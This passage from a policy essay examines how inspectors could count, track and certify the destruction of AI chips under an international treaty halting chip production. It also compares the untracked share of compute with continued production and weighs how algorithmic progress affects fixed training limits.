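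The main weakness is substitution. Arvenia could buy a dead board from a repair shop, give it the serial number of a working H100 and hand it over for destruction. Inspectors would normally catch a relabeled chip by having it respond to a challenge with its secret key, but a dead chip can't respond. They would have to rely on the tag or on a physical feature they had recorded earlier. Inspectors should therefore record those features during the first count, before any of the chips fail.

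A chip's record of memory repairs can sometimes help confirm that it has failed. When an H100 replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one, the repair is permanent, and each chip has room for up to 512 such repairs, according to Nvidia's documentation. A chip that has run out of usable spares is much more likely to be a real failure than one with no repairs. This would have helped with the two H100s that Delta replaced, which had memory faults, but not with the four A100s, because they wouldn't start.

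Destroying broken chips also removes some that could have been fixed. After a halt, many owners would rather send a broken chip to a workshop than give it up. Inspectors could allow this if the workshop were a declared site with its own register and guards. Otherwise, owners could explain a missing chip by saying it was away for repair, as easily as by saying it had broken.

### Spares, parts and resale

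Owners of large sites keep spare capacity so jobs can continue when something fails. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job on hardware like Delta's would need about 5 percent extra to be available 99.9 percent of the time. For the Arvenian site, that would be 2,000 chips. A halt would give owners reason to hold even more, because they could no longer order replacements. The spares would have to be registered and preferably sealed, since nobody running the site would notice if a few hundred idle chips went missing.

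A register also has to track individual chips instead of servers. Of the eight parts that actually failed in the second-hand V100 cluster, five were ordinary processors and two were network cards. When one of those parts fails and no replacement is available, the owner will probably move the working AI chips into other machines. If inspectors had listed only the server, the chips would effectively drop off the register when the owner scrapped it.

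Inspectors could treat sales and transfers like destruction, keeping a chip on the old owner's list until someone has seen it at its new site. If Arvenia sells 1,000 chips abroad and only 980 arrive, Arvenia still has to account for the other 20.

A halt would probably reduce the number of chips that owners retire. Epoch AI built its sales database on the assumption that a chip typically lasts three to six years, but chips can often run longer. Google's cloud service shut off its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's retired its V100s after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that it had never retired an A100 server, as Goedecke notes.

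Chips usually become unprofitable before they fail. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers what anyone will pay for the old one, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). After a halt, no new generation would arrive, so owners would keep their chips running and inspectors would have fewer removals to certify.

If production continues, many old chips will end up with small buyers. The title of the *DumpsterCluster* paper prices its V100s at $60 each, so all 128 would cost less than $8,000. Their combined peak 16-bit speed equals that of about 16 H100s, which is MIRI's limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but continued production could make the same computing power affordable to almost anyone with a garage and a large electricity supply.

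### The untracked share

Continued production has one clear advantage for a count. It makes the chips that inspectors have missed a smaller part of the whole. The calculation is

**untracked share = untracked capacity ÷ (untracked capacity + declared capacity)**

Suppose inspectors have missed 3 percent of the world's computing capacity, about the share smuggled to China through 2025 according to Epoch AI's central estimate. The table shows how that share would change in four hypothetical scenarios. In the first, total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li reports, and inspectors register every new chip. In the other three, production has stopped and the untracked chips sit in storage without wearing out.

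| Scenario | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Production continues | 3% | 1.2% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| Halt, no chips wear out | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Halt, 0.8% of declared chips wear out each year | 3% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Halt, 5% of declared chips wear out each year | 3% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect of wear, at least for the first few years. A loss of 5 percent a year is about six times the replacement rate for Delta's H100s, though some of Titan's chips may have done worse. At Delta's rate, five years of wear would hardly change the untracked share. But if states agreed to destroy 90 percent of their declared chips and did so, it would rise from 3 percent to almost 24 percent.

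The first row is also optimistic, because it assumes that no new chips go missing. Suppose the stock is 45 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.35 million are untracked. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, it would reach about 790 million. If 1 percent of the new chips went missing, the untracked stock would grow to 8.8 million. Its share of the total would fall from 3 percent to 1.1 percent, but it would be more than six times as large as at the start. Even if only one in a thousand new chips went missing, the untracked stock would grow by about 750,000.

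It is far from certain that capacity could grow this fast for three more years. Slower growth would weaken both effects, because fewer new chips would mean less dilution and fewer opportunities for diversion.

### Share or absolute number

The share in the first row of the table falls, but the same 1.35 million H100-equivalents are still missing after three years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so by their argument the falling share does not reduce it.

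Whether they are right depends on what the agreement is for. Suppose two rivals each have 10 million H100-equivalents and sign a deal to keep their computing power roughly equal, but one of them hides another 300,000. If both keep building at 2.6-fold a year, each will have about 176 million declared after three years, and the hidden chips will be too few to affect the balance. If both halt production instead, the hidden chips will give a permanent 3 percent advantage. For this kind of agreement, the hidden chips matter only as a share of the total, so continued production under good monitoring makes old mistakes in the count less serious.

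Now suppose the agreement bans all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as MIRI proposes. The 300,000 hidden chips could pass that limit in about an hour, however many chips the other side has. A secret project could also continue training an existing model, for which MIRI's draft sets a limit ten times lower, at 10²³ operations. Under fixed limits like these, inspectors should care about the absolute number of hidden chips, and a halt helps because it removes the largest source of new untracked chips.

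Some agreements would need both measures. A government might accept a ban on large training runs mainly because it feared falling behind a rival. It would then want to know how much the rival could train in secret and how that compared with its own capacity to respond.

Declared chips would also be a concern. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that openly abandoned the agreement could use its existing chips to move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. A halt would leave the existing chips in place, but the stock available for such a breakout would stop growing. If production continued, the declared stock would become more dangerous each year, even if the count were perfect.

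Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would help little under either kind of agreement. If they ran constantly and failed at 5 percent a year, half would still be working after 13 years. At Delta's failure rate for H100s, half would still be working after more than 80 years, though old chips would presumably start to fail faster long before then.

### Registering new chips at the factory

Continued production would let inspectors register each chip before its first owner received it. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests monitoring high-bandwidth memory, logic dies and later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly. Testing is a natural point for registration because it identifies which chips work. An inspector could record each working chip's serial number and key there, then follow the chip to a declared data center. Inspectors could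 then check the state's declaration of these chips against their own complete list, which they will never have for most of the existing stock.

New chips could also have better security. Scher and colleagues want chips with tamper-resistant features that show whether the chip is training a model or only running one, so that owners could use more of their chips freely, with fewer inspections. After a halt, governments would have to retrofit old chips or do without these features.

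If the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, chips registered at the factory would make up 62 percent of it after one year, 85 percent after two and 94 percent after three. This is a strong argument for continued production if the agreement is about the balance between rivals, but a weaker one if it sets a fixed limit on training, because the old chips would still exist and need to be found.

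Access to new chips could also encourage states to join. The website's treaty would let members buy chips from each other but not sell them to outsiders, so the right to own advanced chips would be one benefit of membership. A complete halt in production would remove that benefit.

One compromise would be to make only as many chips as inspectors certify destroyed. An owner who handed over a dead H100 would receive the right to buy a new, registered chip of equal capacity. The world total would stay fixed, and owners would have a good reason to turn in their dead chips instead of keeping them for parts. But the stock would become more secure only slowly. After five years, new chips would make up about 23 percent of the stock if 5 percent of chips died each year, and about 4 percent at Delta's rate for H100s. Governments would also have to keep at least one chip factory open, and inspectors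 would still need to watch it to make sure it didn't exceed its quota.

The website's treaty is stricter about factories than about chips. Its reasoning is that a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can keep making more for much longer, and that a country might join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. Evidence that chips survive for seven years or more weakens the first point, but the risk of withdrawal remains and is a good argument against leaving large factories idle but intact after a halt.

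### Better algorithms and a fixed stock

Even if a halt fixed the number of chips, developers could do more with them over time. If the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold each year, a job that needed 16 H100s at the start of a halt would need about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. After four years, one good gaming PC might be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

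The same trend makes a hidden stockpile more useful even as its chips wear out. Suppose Arvenia runs its 10,000 secret H100s for five years and loses 5 percent of them each year. About 7,700 would be left. With training methods 243 times as efficient by then, they could do work that would have needed 1.9 million H100s when the halt began.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery after a halt would reduce a safe limit of 16 chips to about two, with little warning.

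This is less of a problem if the agreement aims to keep a balance between rivals. If both sides learn the same methods, their chips become more useful at the same rate and the ratio between them stays the same. A secret discovery would upset the balance, but it would also do so if factories were still running. If the agreement instead sets a fixed limit on training, a hidden stockpile gets more dangerous every year unless the ban on research works. It is hard to predict whether a halt would speed up or slow down this kind of research, because companies that couldn't buy chips would have more reason to look for efficient methods but fewer chips to test them on.

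MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits on training and cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed to keep it.

Lowering the limit would be easier than enforcing it. If it dropped from 16 chips to two, inspectors would suddenly be responsible for thousands of small clusters whose owners had never had to declare them, and many of the chips would have changed hands since they were last recorded. This is another good reason to register small clusters, and even single data center chips, at the start of a halt, when sales records are fresh and most owners have nothing to fear from registering.
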